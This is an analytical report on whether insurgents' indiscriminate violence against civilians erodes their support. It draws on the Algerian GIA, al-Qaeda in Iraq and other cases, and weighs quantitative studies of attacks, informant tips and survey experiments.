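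Some evidence also suggests that the public had turned against the GIA before the massacres. In November 1995 Algerians voted in large numbers in a presidential election, although the GIA had threatened to kill them for it. Hafez cites Abdallah Anas, a member of the FIS's leadership abroad, who acknowledged that GIA violence had raised support for the winner, General Liamine Zeroual. Anas had reason to wish otherwise, which makes his testimony more credible. But Amnesty International noted that violence fell sharply around the election, and took this to mean that the authorities could protect people when they wanted to. Some voters may have turned out because it was safer than usual. Voting for Zeroual also required much less commitment than giving his forces information about the GIA.

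Kalyvas (1999), in *Wanton and Senseless?*, argues that the massacres were largely a response to this loss of support. He sees them as a strategy for punishing civilians who had gone over to the government and deterring others from following, rather than the random slaughter by fanatics that foreign journalists tended to describe. He expects such violence where control is fragmented and unstable, civilians are defecting in large numbers, and the fighting is already escalating. Hafez gives a similar explanation, but emphasises rival rebels as well as the militias. The clearest example is Ktiten, a village in Médéa province, where the GIA claimed to have killed 31 "convicted apostates" in 1997. Most were women and children from the extended family of Benhadjar, whose men had killed Zitouni.

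Killing people because of the family they belong to counts as indiscriminate violence in this report, even if the killers chose that family. Most of the victims at Ktiten died for this reason, and a child whose uncle had joined a rival group had done nothing herself. Kalyvas calls the massacres "mostly targeted and selective", and the killers often did choose particular villages and families. But the survivor from Bentalha said that the attackers had lists and also killed at random, and Kalyvas later treated the killings of 1997 as indiscriminate.

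Attacks on civilians therefore helped to drive away commanders and villages, and the GIA responded to those losses with larger attacks. These reduced its support further, judging by Hattab's departure and the AIS's decision to help the army. It is harder to tell whether the massacres deterred anyone. The Bentalha survivor accepted a gun from the authorities, but he also moved in with relatives and had no plans to return. Other villages may have kept quiet out of fear, and nobody would have heard about them.

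Some victims fit this explanation poorly. Amnesty International received reports that the dead in some massacres included relatives of armed rebels and people who had refused to form militias. Rival rebels might have killed the relatives, but villagers who had turned down the government's weapons are odd targets for a group punishing defection to the government.

### Ideology, money and amnesty

Hafez explains the GIA's feuds mainly by ideology. He argues that an extreme group feels most threatened by moderate rivals with similar roots, because its fighters could join them, and that it is more likely than a moderate group to respond by killing those rivals. The GIA came to hunt for disloyalty among its own fighters. Benhadjar said it killed some of them for listening to a cassette of the FIS's leaders, and one of its founders recalled that the men stopped trusting one another. In 1995 it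 also executed about a hundred members of an ultra-radical faction, allegedly for offences against civilians.

A group that treats its own members like this may collapse however it treats the public. Some of the damage also came from selective rather than indiscriminate violence. The GIA killed Said and Rejjam, whom it accused of plotting, and any of their followers who deserted afterwards may have done so out of loyalty to them.

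Still, the purges and the attacks on civilians are hard to separate. Four months before the GIA executed him, Rejjam had broken with the group over its killing of innocent people. Hafez himself argues that criticism of the attacks threatened the leaders' authority, which gave them a reason to silence the critics. Ideology probably explains why the GIA responded with executions, but the critics would have been less dangerous to it if ordinary Islamists had approved of the violence. Much of the testimony comes from interviews given years later by men who had left the GIA or fought it. Those who left had good reason to present their departure as a matter of conscience.

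The government had also recovered. In 1994 the IMF gave the government $1 billion in credit, its creditors cut its debt payments by $5 billion, and France increased deliveries of military equipment. Defence spending rose from 1.7 per cent of GDP in the mid-1980s to 4.6 per cent. By 1995 the army had an anti-guerrilla force of 60,000, and the authorities had killed or captured three GIA leaders in succession. France was supplying intelligence and breaking up the GIA's networks in France, where Algerian emigrants were an important source of the group's money. The GIA could do little to reduce the government's income, because oil and gas brought in more than 90 per cent of export revenue and the fields lay far from the fighting, with 45,000 soldiers guarding them.

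In 2006 Algeria's prime minister said that about 25,000 Islamists had taken up arms between 1992 and 1997, and claimed that the security forces had killed 17,000 of them. Ashour is somewhat suspicious of the figure because it comes from one side. But if it is even roughly right, an account of the GIA's collapse that leaves out the army is seriously incomplete.

The comparison with the AIS is the best reason to think that the army's strength wasn't the whole explanation. The two groups fought the same government and were of broadly similar size, yet the AIS held its positions and stayed united while the GIA lost ground and fell apart. The main difference in their conduct was how they treated civilians and fellow rebels. The comparison is imperfect because the GIA operated near the capital, where the army was concentrated, and Ashour thinks the AIS never seriously threatened the army. The AIS's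 leader, Mezraq, was also unusually effective, and later persuaded about 7,000 men to disarm without a split.

Amnesty came too late to explain the GIA's decline, since the group had already lost most of its allies by 1999. It did give the remaining fighters a way out, which wanted men need even if they are disgusted with their commanders. Ashour notes that the GIA and AIS both faced repression and were both offered deals. Some GIA factions accepted, but their leaders opposed any deal, so the state had to hunt down the rest.

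### Who carried out the massacres

The Algerian government blamed the massacres on the GIA and similar groups, but many Algerians and foreign observers suspected the government itself. Most of the killings happened in the most heavily militarised part of the country, and Amnesty International found that the security forces had never intervened to stop a massacre. Bentalha had a security post less than a kilometre away and an army barracks about three kilometres away. Survivors said that soldiers with armoured vehicles waited outside the village, turned back some of the people trying to flee, and prevented a neighbouring town's militiamen from coming to help.

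Newspapers close to the government said the army had not intervened because the killers had mined the approaches. Amnesty International thought this unlikely, because villagers and ambulances had come and gone without setting off any mines. It took seriously the possibility that some of the killers had worked with army units or with their consent, but said nobody could establish responsibility without an independent investigation, which the government would not allow. Ghanem concluded from her fieldwork at Bentalha that there was no proof of army involvement in the massacres there and nearby. Her finding carries weight, but it doesn't explain why the army failed to intervene.

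Some also allege that the security services had infiltrated the GIA's leadership and encouraged atrocities to destroy its popular support. CISAC notes that no independent source has confirmed this. If it were true, the government would have been partly responsible for the GIA's self-destruction. That would still count as backlash, because such a plan could succeed only if killing civilians reduced the group's support.

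Mundy's criticism extends beyond who was responsible at Bentalha. In *"Wanton and Senseless" Revisited* (2013), he argues that researchers have imposed their theories of civil war on massacres whose basic facts remain contested and ambiguous. In his earlier thesis, he describes reports of soldiers, insurgents, militiamen and criminals posing as one another, though he accepts that the evidence for this is anecdotal. Often nobody knows whether the killers had a political motive. He also finds it puzzling that the massacres increased while elections were becoming routine and the FIS was moving towards peace.

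This is a serious problem for Kalyvas's explanation. It would be circular to infer that the GIA attacked a village because its inhabitants had deserted the group, and then use the attack as evidence that the GIA punished deserters. Ktiten doesn't have this problem because the GIA claimed the killings, but most massacres lack such clear evidence.

The case for backlash mostly doesn't depend on who carried out the massacres of 1997. The GIA's commanders had left and the AIS had taken its territory before the largest massacres. Ashour also thinks that the massacres pushed the AIS towards its ceasefire, whoever committed them. Suspicion of the army didn't necessarily help the GIA either, because Islamists who blamed the secret services for the atrocities often said that the GIA was working for those services.

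### How much backlash explains

Backlash is probably the main reason the GIA lost its leading position among the rebels between 1995 and 1997. Its attacks on civilians gave commanders a reason to leave and villagers a reason to accept weapons from a government many of them had voted against. Its purges also weakened it a lot, and without them some of the commanders might have stayed and argued.

Whether backlash saved the government is much less clear. The state had oil revenue, foreign credit and French help, and would probably have survived even a rebellion that spared civilians. The AIS came closer to sparing them, and it still disarmed on poor terms, although the GIA's reputation contributed to that. So killing civilians probably didn't deprive the GIA of a victory it could have won, but it isolated the group, which allowed amnesty and police work to finish it off.

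Even this took a long time. The GIA began killing civilians in large numbers in 1993 and lasted until about 2004. It survived for about twelve years in all, longer than the eight-year average that Cronin gives for terrorist groups. The Algerian president later put the war's death toll at 150,000. Some people who rejected the GIA's methods also kept fighting. Hattab's GSPC still had thousands of fighters after the GIA had gone, and in 2007 it became al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa.

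## Telling backlash from military defeat in other cases

The GIA fell apart while the army it was fighting grew stronger, so it is hard to say how much of its collapse was self-inflicted. The same problem arises with most armed groups that lose public support, because their enemies' strength or tactics usually change at the same time. To separate backlash from military defeat, it helps to find out what changed first, who changed sides, what else was happening, and what the group's own leaders thought had gone wrong. The evidence is fullest for al-Qaeda in Iraq, which lost most of its allies and territory in 2006 and 2007.

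### What al-Qaeda's leaders feared

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, fought the American occupation and also sent bombers against Iraq's Shia majority. His Sunni fighters relied on Sunni Arabs in western Iraq, above all in Anbar province, for shelter and allies. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, thought Zarqawi was putting this support at risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Zawahiri-Zarqawi Letter* lists three tactical problems that he raised in his *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi*, dated 9 July 2005: the indiscriminate attacks on Shia, the beheading of hostages and the neglect of popular support. He also used the Taliban as a warning because, according to a West Point digest, *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, he thought they had let only students and the people of Kandahar take part in government, so other Afghans did not defend them when the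 Americans invaded.

ODNI (2005), the American intelligence office that published the letter, summarised one of its points as the need for popular support "at least until jihadist rule has been established". If that is a fair summary, Zawahiri saw dependence on the public as temporary. A movement needs people to hide it until it runs the police and the courts and can force them to obey.

Another al-Qaeda leader, known as Atiyah, wrote to Zarqawi much more bluntly later in 2005. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Atiyah's Letter to Zarqawi* summarises his complaint that Zarqawi had alienated fellow Sunnis and reduced support for al-Qaeda everywhere by attacking popular Sunni leaders and by bombing hotels in Amman that November.

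The American government made both letters public, and it had an obvious interest in showing al-Qaeda divided. The Hudson Institute's *The Zawahiri Letter and the Strategy of al-Qaeda* concludes that textual analysis cannot prove Zawahiri's letter genuine, though nothing in the text clearly marks it as a fake. If the letters are genuine, they are unusually good evidence, because the writers wanted Zarqawi to win and told him privately that his methods were losing him support, months before the tribal revolt that most damaged his organisation.

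### Four failed revolts and one that spread

Anbar's tribes had begun to turn on al-Qaeda before Zawahiri wrote. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) describes four attempts to break away between 2004 and early 2006, each by Sunnis whom al-Qaeda's brutality had alienated.

The Albu Nimr, a large tribe, approached the Americans in early 2004 and offered men in return for money and weapons. The Americans assigned them one detachment of a dozen soldiers. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In the spring of 2005 the Albu Mahal formed a militia around al-Qaim, near the Syrian border, but got little American help and had lost the town by September. A militia called the Desert Protectors recruited perhaps 1,000 men that autumn but broke up when the Americans insisted that its members serve away from home.

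The Anbar People's Council looked more promising. Seventeen tribal elders organised it in late 2005, and many of its members were insurgents who had fought the Americans. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police station during one of the council's recruitment drives and killed seventy people. By the end of the month it had also killed almost half of the founding elders, and the council disbanded.

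That autumn Sheikh Sattar, from the smaller Albu Risha tribe, tried again in Ramadi. His movement had a much narrower base than the council, but the local American commander, Colonel Sean MacFarland, agreed to protect his men against counterattack. This revolt, the Anbar Awakening, survived. During 2007 it spread across central Iraq as a militia called the Sons of Iraq, and the United States paid each member $300 a month. By the end of the year the militia had 100,000 members, and most of the Sunni insurgency had changed sides.

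This sequence comes close to testing Kalyvas's protection argument, because the killers were the same and the tribes were similar, but only some of the tribes had an ally able to defend them. Tribes were already angry in 2004, and if anger had been enough, the Albu Nimr or the council should have succeeded. Lack of protection seems to have been decisive in three of the four failures, though it doesn't explain the end of the Desert Protectors.

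It is less clear that indiscriminate violence caused the anger. The council's founders resented al-Qaeda's crimes and its seizure of their smuggling income. Al-Qaeda's assassination of a sheikh for working with the Americans was selective. The revolt is therefore better evidence of how allies react when a group robs and murders them than of how civilians react to random bombing.

Al-Qaeda's indiscriminate violence may have hurt it more by provoking the Shia. It didn't need anything from them, but their militias retaliated against the Sunnis, whom it did need. After al-Qaeda blew up a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006, the militias drove Sunnis out of one Baghdad neighbourhood after another. By mid-2007 they had emptied perhaps half of a Sunni area where more than 1.5 million people had lived. Biddle and colleagues suspect that if Sunni insurgents changed sides because they expected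 to lose, fear of these militias mattered at least as much as the American reinforcements.

### Testing the revolt against the troop surge

In January 2007 President George W. Bush announced that he would send about 30,000 more soldiers to Iraq, in what became known as the surge. The new commander, General David Petraeus, moved troops from large bases to small posts among civilians. Monthly civilian deaths then fell from more than 1,700 in May to around 500 in December. Some analysts credited the surge and others the Awakening. A few thought sectarian killing had declined because it had already driven Sunnis and Shia to live apart.

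Biddle and colleagues reject the idea that violence in Iraq fell because sectarian killing had already separated Sunnis and Shia. Anbar was among the most violent provinces, even though it was almost entirely Sunni and had no mixed neighbourhoods to separate. In Baghdad, Shia militias that had taken over a mixed district went on to attack the Sunni district next to it, and they still had many Sunni areas left to attack when the violence fell.

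"Testing the Surge" compares the surge with the revolt by looking at when the Sons of Iraq formed in each place. If the surge was enough by itself, violence should already have been falling quickly before the local militia appeared. If the surge needed the militia's help, the decline should have sped up afterwards. The study used interviews with seventy coalition officers to date the militia's start in 38 areas, and military incident reports to measure the trend in violence over the three months before and after. It expressed each month's incidents as a percentage of the area's worst month, so that quiet and violent areas counted equally.

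On average, violence fell each month by 2.5% of its worst monthly level before the militia formed and by 5.8% afterwards. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Biddle and colleagues regard only three of the other 14 as clear evidence that the surge alone reduced violence, because most of the rest had unusually many troops or little violence at the start. They estimate that, without the Sons of Iraq, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last surge brigade left in July 2008.

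They argue that the revolt and the surge each supplied what the other lacked. Former insurgents knew who the remaining al-Qaeda members were, which houses they used and where they had planted bombs. American troops could act on that information and keep the informants alive.

The averages, however, combine two very different groups of areas. In half of the areas, violence was still rising when the militia formed, and it then began to fall in all of them. In the other nineteen, the trend improved in only five. The published averages imply that the monthly decline in those nineteen areas slowed from about 12 points to about 2. Some slowing is unavoidable where little violence remains. But the same split between the two groups would also appear if violence rose and fell for other reasons and the militias happened to form at different points in that rise and fall. Biddle and colleagues got similar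 overall results using periods of one to twelve months, which makes an accident of timing less likely. But they had no comparison group of similar areas without the Sons of Iraq.

*Testing the Surge* interviewed only coalition officers. It acknowledges that, without systematic evidence of what Sunnis were thinking, it can't entirely rule out that the surge caused most of the realignment. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, object that violence had generally peaked before the surge and that several other trends probably contributed. A review on the blog Musings on Iraq, *Critique of “Testing The Surge”* (2012), disputes the paper's account of the Baghdad fighting as an unrelenting battle for territory.

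The conclusion that both were necessary is plausible, but it rests more on the four failed revolts than on the 38 areas. Backlash against al-Qaeda in Iraq began first but did little lasting damage until a strong army supported it. That army had already been fighting the insurgency for nearly four years without defeating it.

### The return as Islamic State

American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, and the Sons of Iraq then depended on a Shia-led government that distrusted them. They had negotiated their contracts with American soldiers rather than with the government, and many of their leaders had wanted American commanders to keep Iraqi forces out of their areas. The prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, found permanent jobs for only some members, and his security forces arrested others.

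Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch had meanwhile renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq. It assassinated militia leaders, freed prisoners and expanded into Syria during the civil war there. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, and later that month it renamed itself Islamic State. That autumn it killed hundreds of the Albu Nimr, the tribe that had tried to break with it ten years earlier.

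Many Sunnis still hated the group, and it hadn't won them back by becoming gentler, but nobody was protecting them from it. It held territory until 2019, when a much larger military campaign by Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces, with American air power, took the last of it.

### Amman: a collapse in the polls

The hotel bombings that Atiyah complained of took place on 9 November 2005 and killed about sixty people, including guests at a wedding. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2005, about 60 per cent of Jordanians had at least some confidence in Osama bin Laden. A year later, about a quarter did. The share who thought suicide bombing of civilians was often or sometimes justified fell from 57 to 29 per cent.

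The surveys were a year apart, so news of the killing in Iraq could also have changed some minds. But the drop was very large, and the bombings were the obvious event in that year that would have shocked Jordanians. Zarqawi evidently saw the danger, since he issued a recording denying that he had aimed at the wedding.

Evidence that the bombings damaged his organisation is harder to find. Jordanian intelligence reportedly helped the Americans find Zarqawi, whom they killed in June 2006, but it had been hunting him since well before the bombings. Al-Qaeda in Iraq appointed a successor and remained powerful in Anbar for months. Most of the Jordanians who had changed their minds were not hiding its fighters, so losing their admiration did not deprive the group of places to operate, as the revolt in Anbar did.

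### Omagh and Luxor: looking at the dates

The Real IRA broke away from the Provisional IRA in 1997 because it rejected the Northern Ireland peace process. On 15 August 1998, its car bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, both Protestants and Catholics. Callers had given misleading warnings, and the police had moved shoppers towards the bomb. The group apologised, said it had not meant to kill civilians, and declared a ceasefire within weeks.

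By 2000 the Real IRA was attacking targets in London. Its gunmen killed two soldiers at a base in Northern Ireland in 2009, and in 2012 it merged with other dissidents to form what is usually called the New IRA. The Omagh bombing may have kept it from growing. But in May 1998, three months before the bombing, 71 per cent of voters in Northern Ireland had backed the peace agreement. The Real IRA had little mainstream support to lose, and it could survive on a few committed people who already disagreed with most of their neighbours. Police work also hurt it. An informer working for American and British intelligence helped to convict its leader, Michael McKevitt, in 2003.

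The Luxor attack at first looks like a much better example of backlash. On 17 November 1997, gunmen from the Egyptian group al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya killed 58 foreigners and four Egyptians at a temple there. Egyptians were horrified, and the group gave up its campaign. Its leaders in Egypt and abroad endorsed a ceasefire in March 1999 and largely kept to it.

The group's imprisoned leaders, however, had called for a ceasefire in July 1997, four months before the massacre. Years of arrests and shootings had already worn the organisation down. Some leaders in exile rejected the ceasefire, and the attackers may have wanted to wreck it. Public revulsion and the damage to tourism, on which many Egyptians depended for a living, probably strengthened the prisoners' case. The backlash seems to have hastened a decision the group was already moving towards, but it can't explain why the prisoners called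 for a ceasefire.

### Boko Haram: a split that helped the insurgency

In Nigeria, some of the clearest opposition to killing Muslim civilians came from other jihadists. In January 2012 Boko Haram attacked the mostly Muslim city of Kano and killed about 185 people. Days later a faction called Ansaru announced itself and condemned the killing of Muslims. Ansaru remained small, and Boko Haram's leader, Abubakar Shekau, later captured a large area of the north-east.

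Shekau lost most of that territory in 2015, mainly to the armies of Nigeria, Chad and Niger. Civilians helped, including a militia that residents of the city of Maiduguri had formed in 2013 to identify Boko Haram members for the army. Boko Haram punished whole communities for this, much as the GIA had done. So Shekau was already weaker when his group split again.

Shekau had pledged allegiance to Islamic State in 2015. The next year Islamic State replaced him with Abu Musab al-Barnawi, who criticised attacks on mosques and markets that Muslims used. Shekau refused to step down and kept control of part of the organisation. Barnawi's side, the Islamic State West Africa Province, focused more on attacking soldiers and taxed villagers instead of just looting them, though it also killed civilians. It became the stronger faction, and in May 2021 its fighters cornered Shekau, who blew himself up.

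Shekau lost his followers and eventually his life partly because he killed Muslims, so one could call this a successful backlash. But personal rivalry and Islamic State's backing for his opponents also contributed. The insurgency continued under people who were less hated and better at living among civilians, so the Nigerian government wasn't obviously better off.

### Somalia: an uprising that lost its ally

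Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, controls much of the countryside in southern and central Somalia. The Hawadle clan rose against the group in the central region of Hiraan in 2022. According to an account carried by Hiiraan Online, the clan's anger grew after al-Shabaab took over the road east from Beledweyne, the regional capital, in 2021. The group had already blocked a road to Mogadishu, so its new checkpoint in effect cut off an area suffering from severe drought. The blockade hurt people regardless of what they had done individually, but it was not a massacre, so the uprising is only loosely a response to indiscriminate violence.

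The clan took up arms first. President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud then declared "all-out war" in August 2022 and sent troops to fight beside its militias. By early 2023 al-Shabaab had left most of Hiraan and neighbouring Middle Shabelle, as well as parts of two other regions. Crisis Group's *Sustaining Gains in Somalia’s Offensive against Al-Shabaab* (2023) attributed most of the progress to alliances with clan militias that resented the group. Some officials boasted that al-Shabaab would lose all its territory by mid-2024.

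The government struggled to hold what it had won. Many recruits left after training, and the government never worked out a clear role for the militias. Al-Shabaab attacked again in February 2025. By then it had made roughly the kind of changes that Zarqawi had been advised to make but did not. Crisis Group's *New Chapter, Same Stalemate* (2026) reports that al-Shabaab replaced some of its leaders, agreed not to fight some of the militias that had driven it out, and promised residents that it would not take revenge.

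Al-Shabaab retook most of Hiraan and Middle Shabelle in the first half of 2025, leaving territorial control much as it had been before the uprising. In July it captured Moqokori, a town populated mostly by the Hawadle. It did worse near the capital, where Somali and African Union troops with foreign air support drove it out of several towns. In June 2026, Crisis Group described the war as a stalemate, with al-Shabaab still holding large parts of central Somalia.

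The alliance behind the uprising has weakened further since then. Axadle's *Xawaadle elders and Al-Shabaab reportedly reach truce in Hiiraan* reports that in October 2026 al-Shabaab announced a truce under which Hawadle elders would stop the militias from recruiting or sheltering in clan areas. allAfrica's *Beyond the Battlefield* advises caution because the announcement came from al-Shabaab. Soon afterwards, seven people died in fighting between al-Shabaab and militiamen at Tardo, and the local administrator doubted that the agreement was real.

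Whether or not the elders signed anything, many Hawadle are now in open dispute with the federal government, their former ally. They accuse it of breaking a power-sharing deal by backing another term for the president of Hirshabelle, the state that includes Hiraan. Lawmakers re-elected him on 24 October. In November WardheerNews' *Al-Shabaab Exploits Hiiraan Political Crisis as Army Fractures* (2026) reported that local forces were abandoning the front lines. Later that month, according to an unconfirmed account in The Rio Times' *Somali Clan Leader Rallies Armed Fighters* (2026), hundreds of fighters gathered in Beledweyne, where the Hawadle's traditional leader told them to prepare for an unspecified task.

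UN monitors reported in August 2026 that al-Shabaab's income from extortion in Mogadishu had fallen from $12–15 million a month to $5–9 million. ABC Color's *Desplazados, extorsión y fatiga de donantes* (2026) recounts that they attributed the fall to government security operations and drought, not to people's refusal to pay. Residents of a camp for displaced people in Beledweyne were still afraid to criticise the group by name.

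### What each group lost

Attacks on civilians revolted the public in all these cases, but public revulsion is a poor predictor of which groups survived. Only al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya ended its campaign for good, and its imprisoned members had proposed doing so before the Luxor attack. Al-Qaeda in Iraq and al-Shabaab suffered their greatest losses when angry locals fought alongside an army, and both regained ground after those alliances weakened.

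| Case | Lost popularity | Organisational damage | Lasting decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2005–08 | Yes, among Sunni tribes and insurgents | Severe: lost most of its allies and territory, with the US army's help | No: captured Mosul in 2014 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq after Amman, 2005 | Yes, very sharply in Jordan | Little that clearly followed from the bombings | No |
| Real IRA after Omagh, 1998 | Yes, but it had little mainstream support to lose | A ceasefire, then arrests | Remained small, but resumed attacks by 2000 |
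| Al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya after Luxor, 1997 | Yes | Mostly earlier, from repression | Yes, but the move towards a ceasefire had already begun |
| Boko Haram, 2012–21 | Yes, including among jihadists | Splits and the death of Shekau; lost most territory to armies | For Shekau's faction, but not for the insurgency |
| Al-Shabaab in central Somalia, 2022–26 | Yes, among the Hawadle and other clans | Lost most of two regions and parts of two more | No: retook most of Hiraan and Middle Shabelle in 2025 |

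## Measuring how civilians respond to harm

Polls in Jordan and the revolt in Anbar show how people reacted to some of al-Qaeda's worst violence. To learn how civilians usually react when an armed group kills someone nearby, researchers have to compare many places or many people, often in countries where answering survey questions honestly could get someone killed.

A villager asked whether he supports the rebels will probably say whatever seems safe. If foreigners are paying for his village's new well, he may also say what he thinks will keep the money coming. Others will refuse to answer, and their views may well differ from those of people who do. So researchers either disguise the question or count something that should change if civilians react to harm, such as rebel attacks or calls to a tip line.

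| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | What people are willing to say | The views of people who lie or refuse out of fear |
| Disguised questions | The average attitude of a group of people | What any one person thinks, and whether he would act on it |
| Counts of rebel attacks | What the rebels do after civilians die | Why the number changed, and whether the attacks moved elsewhere |
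| Counts of tips | What civilians tell the authorities | People who want to inform but don't dare, and information that goes to the rebels |

### Insurgent attacks in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro (2012), in *Who Takes the Blame?*, studied what insurgents in Iraq did in the weeks after civilians died. They tracked each of the country's 104 districts weekly from February 2004 to February 2009. They took data on about 169,000 insurgent attacks from American military reports and data on civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that counts deaths mainly from press reports.

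The study focuses on collateral damage, meaning civilians who die when one side attacks the other. If a roadside bomb meant for an American convoy kills a shopkeeper, the study counts him as a victim of the insurgents. It uses separate categories for sectarian murders and for bodies that unknown killers left in the street. Its main results therefore concern carelessness more than the deliberate massacre of civilians, and people may well judge the two differently.

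Simply comparing violent districts with quiet ones would be misleading, because places with more fighting have more of everything. Condra and Shapiro instead compared each district with itself a week earlier. In simplified form, their model is:

change in attacks this week = *a* × change in coalition killings last week + *b* × change in insurgent killings last week + controls

Attacks are measured per 100,000 residents. The controls include population density, unemployment and a separate baseline for each type of area (Sunni, Shia, Kurdish or mixed) in each half-year. These baselines should account for slow political changes such as the Anbar revolt.

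The comparison relies on chance differences in how many civilians die. Whether someone is walking past a window when a bomb goes off is largely random, so a week with more civilian deaths may otherwise resemble a week with fewer. The data give this some support. The number of attacks in a district one week had a correlation of 0.95 with the number the next, but for civilian deaths the correlation was only 0.04 when the coalition was responsible and 0.14 when the insurgents were. Condra and Shapiro also checked whether future deaths "predicted" current attacks, which would have suggested that something else was driving both, and found that they didn't.

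Killing civilians set back both the coalition and the insurgents. Insurgent attacks rose the following week by 0.0027 per 100,000 people for each additional civilian the coalition killed, and fell by 0.0168 for each additional civilian the insurgents killed.

These effects are very small. In an average district, with about 277,000 people and six attacks a week, insurgents would have had to kill about 21 more civilians for the next week's attacks to fall by one. When an insurgent incident killed civilians, it typically killed 3.7, which implies a drop of about a sixth of an attack. The effect looks larger in mixed districts during unusually deadly weeks, where Condra and Shapiro estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in insurgent killings cut attacks by about 12 per cent.

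They also tried a second method, matching districts with similar levels and trends of violence over the previous five weeks. This gave a much larger estimate for the coalition, 0.16 extra attacks per 100,000 people for each civilian it killed, or about 0.9 extra attacks after a typical incident in an average district. The estimate for the insurgents was 0.019 fewer attacks for each civilian they killed, which was close to the first result but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports about 3.6 fewer attacks after a typical insurgent incident in a mixed district, but its own figures give about 0.4, so the larger number is probably a mistake.

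The two methods' estimates of how much a coalition killing increased attacks differ by a factor of about sixty. They also differ on which side's killings hurt it more per death. Condra and Shapiro warn that the methods use different samples and their results needn't match exactly, but a gap that large makes the study much better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. After insurgent killings, attacks fell for only a week and then rose in the second, whereas the increase after coalition killings lasted between two and five weeks.

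The national averages mostly reflect mixed and urban districts. In Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular, Condra and Shapiro found no reliable fall in attacks after insurgents killed civilians, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reaction. The clearest reaction came from areas where many people already opposed the insurgents, rather than from the Sunni population they most depended on.

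Sectarian killings had no detectable effect on attacks against the coalition and the Iraqi government, which is a problem for the broad backlash claim. Identified militias carried out these killings deliberately, so they are closer to indiscriminate violence as defined here. But this is a limited test, because a Sunni group that murdered Shia might have suffered in other ways, such as retaliation by Shia militias.

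Condra and Shapiro think attacks fell because civilians gave the coalition more information. Gunfights and roadside bombs, which a neighbour might notice someone preparing, followed the expected pattern, while rocket and mortar attacks, which are harder to prevent with a tip, did not. But they had no detailed figures for coalition troop numbers, and soldiers may have searched a neighbourhood more thoroughly after a bomb killed people there, which could also have reduced attacks without anyone informing.

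### Tips to the authorities

Armies keep records of civilian tips secret, so nobody had counted how often civilians informed until Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, obtained declassified weekly figures for thirteen Iraqi provinces. The figures cover about a year from June 2007. Iraqis gave tips by telephone, by email and in person. The best-known channel was an anonymous hotline, 130, which police officers from Northern Ireland had helped set up.

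Shaver and Shapiro counted only the tips that officials had judged useful, because many calls were not real tips. According to an American military document that they quote in a 2016 draft of their study, three out of four callers were harassing the operators or threatening to kill them, apparently because insurgents wanted to tie up the lines. *Information and Communication Technologies, Wartime Informing, and Insurgent Violence*, a study of the tip line in Basra, found that on some days about 1,200 false calls came in for every five real tips.

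They then compared the weekly change in tips with the change in civilian deaths the week before, much as Condra and Shapiro had done with attacks. Each additional civilian the insurgents killed brought about 0.2 more useful tips. In a week when insurgents killed any civilians, they typically killed four, so the authorities could expect about one extra tip in a province that typically received two dozen a week. For each additional civilian the coalition killed, it received about 0.64 fewer tips, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis weighted the provinces differently.

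A single tip can greatly help an army that can't find its enemy. According to American records, some individual tips led to raids that captured large stores of weapons and important insurgents. Most tips presumably achieved far less, and the study doesn't estimate how many attacks an average tip prevented. In the 2016 draft, the estimated gain was 0.5 tips for each civilian the insurgents killed, more than twice the published figure. The effect had the same sign in both versions, which is reassuring, but its size is rather uncertain.

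This is the most direct evidence that civilians punish insurgents by informing, as Kalyvas's theory predicts. It probably understates how many wanted to inform, because insurgents stopped people at improvised checkpoints, looked through the calls they had made, and tortured and killed those they caught informing. A person angry with the coalition could punish it just by keeping quiet, which most Iraqis did anyway. This difference in risk might explain why coalition killings affected the number of tips more than insurgent killings did, if they really did.

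The data don't include tips to the insurgents. They also come from a period when the American army was at its strongest in Iraq and the Sons of Iraq were spreading, so the same killings might have produced fewer tips in 2005.

### A disguised question in Afghanistan

In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) measured attitudes where asking about them directly would have been dangerous. In early 2011 their interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. The Taliban, a mainly Pashtun movement, were fighting the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition. Interviewers had to negotiate access with village elders and Taliban leaders, and on average three other people were present at each interview.

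The method is called an endorsement experiment. Some of the men heard about a proposal to reform Afghan prisons and rated their agreement with it on a five-point scale. A second group heard that the same proposal came from the Taliban, and a third heard that it came from foreign forces. Each man got a randomly chosen version, so the groups should have had similar views on prisons. If the men who heard the Taliban's name liked the proposal less, it was probably because they disliked the Taliban.

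In an invented example, the average score is 3.5 without an endorser and 3.2 with the Taliban as endorser, so the Taliban's name lowers the score by 0.3 points. If the drop is 0.4 points among men whom the Taliban have harmed and 0.2 among the rest, harm is associated with slightly lower support for the Taliban. Nobody in the village can tell what a particular man thinks of the Taliban, because he hears only one version of the proposal and gives his opinion only of prisons.

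The method works only if both sides could plausibly back the same policy. Lyall and colleagues list four such policies in a 2011 version of the paper: prison reform, direct elections to district councils, reform of the election commission and a stronger anti-corruption office. Pooling the answers makes it less likely that the result reflects something particular to one policy, such as prison reform. Few men refused to answer, which also makes the result more reliable.

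Before hearing the proposals, the men said whether either side had harmed them or their families in the past year. Men who reported harm by ISAF supported ISAF much less and the Taliban much more. Men who reported harm by the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and ISAF barely more.

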